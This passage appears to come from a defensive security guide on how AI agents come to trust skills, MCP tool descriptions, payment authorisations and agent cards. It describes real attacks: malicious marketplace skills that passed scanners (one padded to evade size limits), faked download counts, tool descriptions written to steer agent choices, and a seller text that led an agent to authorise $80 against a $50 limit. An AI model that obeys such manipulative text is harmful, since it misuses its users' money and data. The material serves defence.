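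*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes recording, separately from the signature, whether anyone has tested that a skill behaves as its manifest says. Until a skill passes this test, a person would approve every irreversible action the agent takes with it, even if the signature is valid. Afterwards, the agent would need approval only for actions outside the tested list. This would give the shop a reason to test its refund skill properly.

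### Malicious skills that passed marketplace checks

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills used by the AI agent OpenClaw. After several waves of malicious skills in early 2026, it began screening submissions with its own scanner, ClawScan, and with the malware-checking service VirusTotal. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May.

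One of the five skills that Unit 42 reported to ClawHub was presented as an assistant for financial traders on Apple computers. Its required setup step installed data-stealing software, yet ClawHub's automated audit displayed "Pass". More than 300 skills in an earlier campaign had followed the same pattern. Another of the five contained 22 megabytes of filler, which put the file over many scanners' size limits. Its audit page also showed an overall pass. ClawHub removed all five after the report.

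Nobody had forged these marks. They were genuine results of ClawHub's own checks, which had missed the malware.

*MalSkills* (2026) searched seven marketplaces with a new detector, which flagged 620 skills. Manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, so about a third of the detector's warnings were wrong. Of the 400, 262 were previously unreported and came from three marketplaces that advertise security checks.

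Scanners disagree partly because the same action can be harmless in one skill and dangerous in another. A backup skill may have a good reason to read private files, but a weather skill doesn't. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which compares three families of scanners on 67,453 skills, therefore treats trust as a relation between a skill's stated purpose, the powers it requests and the setting in which the agent works. The shop should judge its refund skill the same way rather than rely on a general "Pass".

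Popularity is an even weaker signal. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* reports that researchers at the security company Silverfort inflated a test skill's download count until the skill ranked first in its category. Users and agents then ran it about 3,900 times in six days. OpenClaw agents were also exposed because their search results take download counts into account.

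### Why can a signed tool description be harmful?

Agents often use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tool servers. The server sends a description of each tool, and the agent reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use and how.

Suppose the currency tool's description tells the agent to prefer that tool to every other. The publisher wrote and signed that instruction, so the signature is valid and the provenance is accurate. In an ordinary program, the description would be a label for people to read, but an agent reads it with the same model that makes its decisions, so a false or manipulative sentence can change what the agent does.

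The engineer Nik Kale makes this argument in a guest article for VentureBeat and adds a second problem. A tool server runs on somebody else's computer, and its operator can change what it does weeks after the shop has reviewed it. The signed description would stay the same even if the server started copying customers' data. Similarly, one of the skills that Unit 42 found fetched its financial recommendations from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change them without touching the installed files.

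Kale proposes a program between the agent and the tool server that checks three things on every call: that the tool is the one the agent accepted earlier, that the server contacts only the addresses it declared, and that the response has the expected form. The second check requires the shop to observe the server's connections, which it usually can't do when another company runs the server. Kale rates the remaining risk from harmful descriptions as high. A tool may pass all three checks if its only fault is a description that persuades the agent to choose it, so a person should review each description before the agent sees it. The shop can also store a digest of the description and block the tool if the text changes.

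Manipulated text can also lead to a valid signature on the wrong decision. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign authorisations for purchases by AI agents. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller's catalogue states that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and the seller's tool returns the same range. The agent prepares an authorisation for $80, the user approves it, and the seller charges the full amount with every signature valid.

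The attack also required a weakened instruction in the agent that was supposed to catch such changes, and the researchers ran it on their own test system. They recommend a fixed rule outside the model that compares the authorisation with the user's original limit. The agent could then read prices from a seller's text, but that text could never raise the limit.

### Signed agent cards

Before one agent sends work to another, it may read the other's agent card, a short document that lists that agent's identity, address and abilities. An attacker who replaces the card can redirect the work to a different server. Aviv and colleagues describe agent cards as "unsigned by spec" and list tampering with them among 48 threats to a payment protocol.

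Version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines a way to sign agent cards. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the AG2 software framework, explains that signing and checking are both optional and that neither requires the other. An agent may therefore publish an unsigned card or accept a signed one without checking it.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the verifier can fetch the public key it needs to check a signature from an address given with that signature. If it accepts any address, an attacker can sign a false card and give the address of their own key. The verifier should accept only addresses in its trust root.

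Red Hat engineers have built a stricter check for Rossoctl, an experimental system for managing agents on Kubernetes. Rossoctl already checked the running agent's identity but had no evidence of who had produced its card, according to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026). The pipeline that builds the agent now also signs the card through Sigstore. Before activating a signed card, Rossoctl verifies the signature, checks that the signer matches the expected repository and workflow, and confirms the entry in the transparency log. It also records the source commit for later investigation.

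Teams can start with a dry run, which Red Hat calls audit mode. When they turn on enforcement, Rossoctl refuses cards whose signatures fail the check but still accepts unsigned cards. Red Hat chose this so that older agents keep working. An attacker who can replace a stored card could get past the check with an unsigned one (form 4). Rossoctl could reduce the risk by recording which agents have had signed cards and refusing unsigned replacements for them, much as pnpm's policy does for packages.

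A correctly signed card doesn't show that the agent has the abilities listed on it. Red Hat treats that as a separate problem and plans to address it later. If a card lists fraud detection, the shop can check which pipeline produced the card and which program is serving it, but it has to test the agent on known cases to find out whether the agent can detect fraud.
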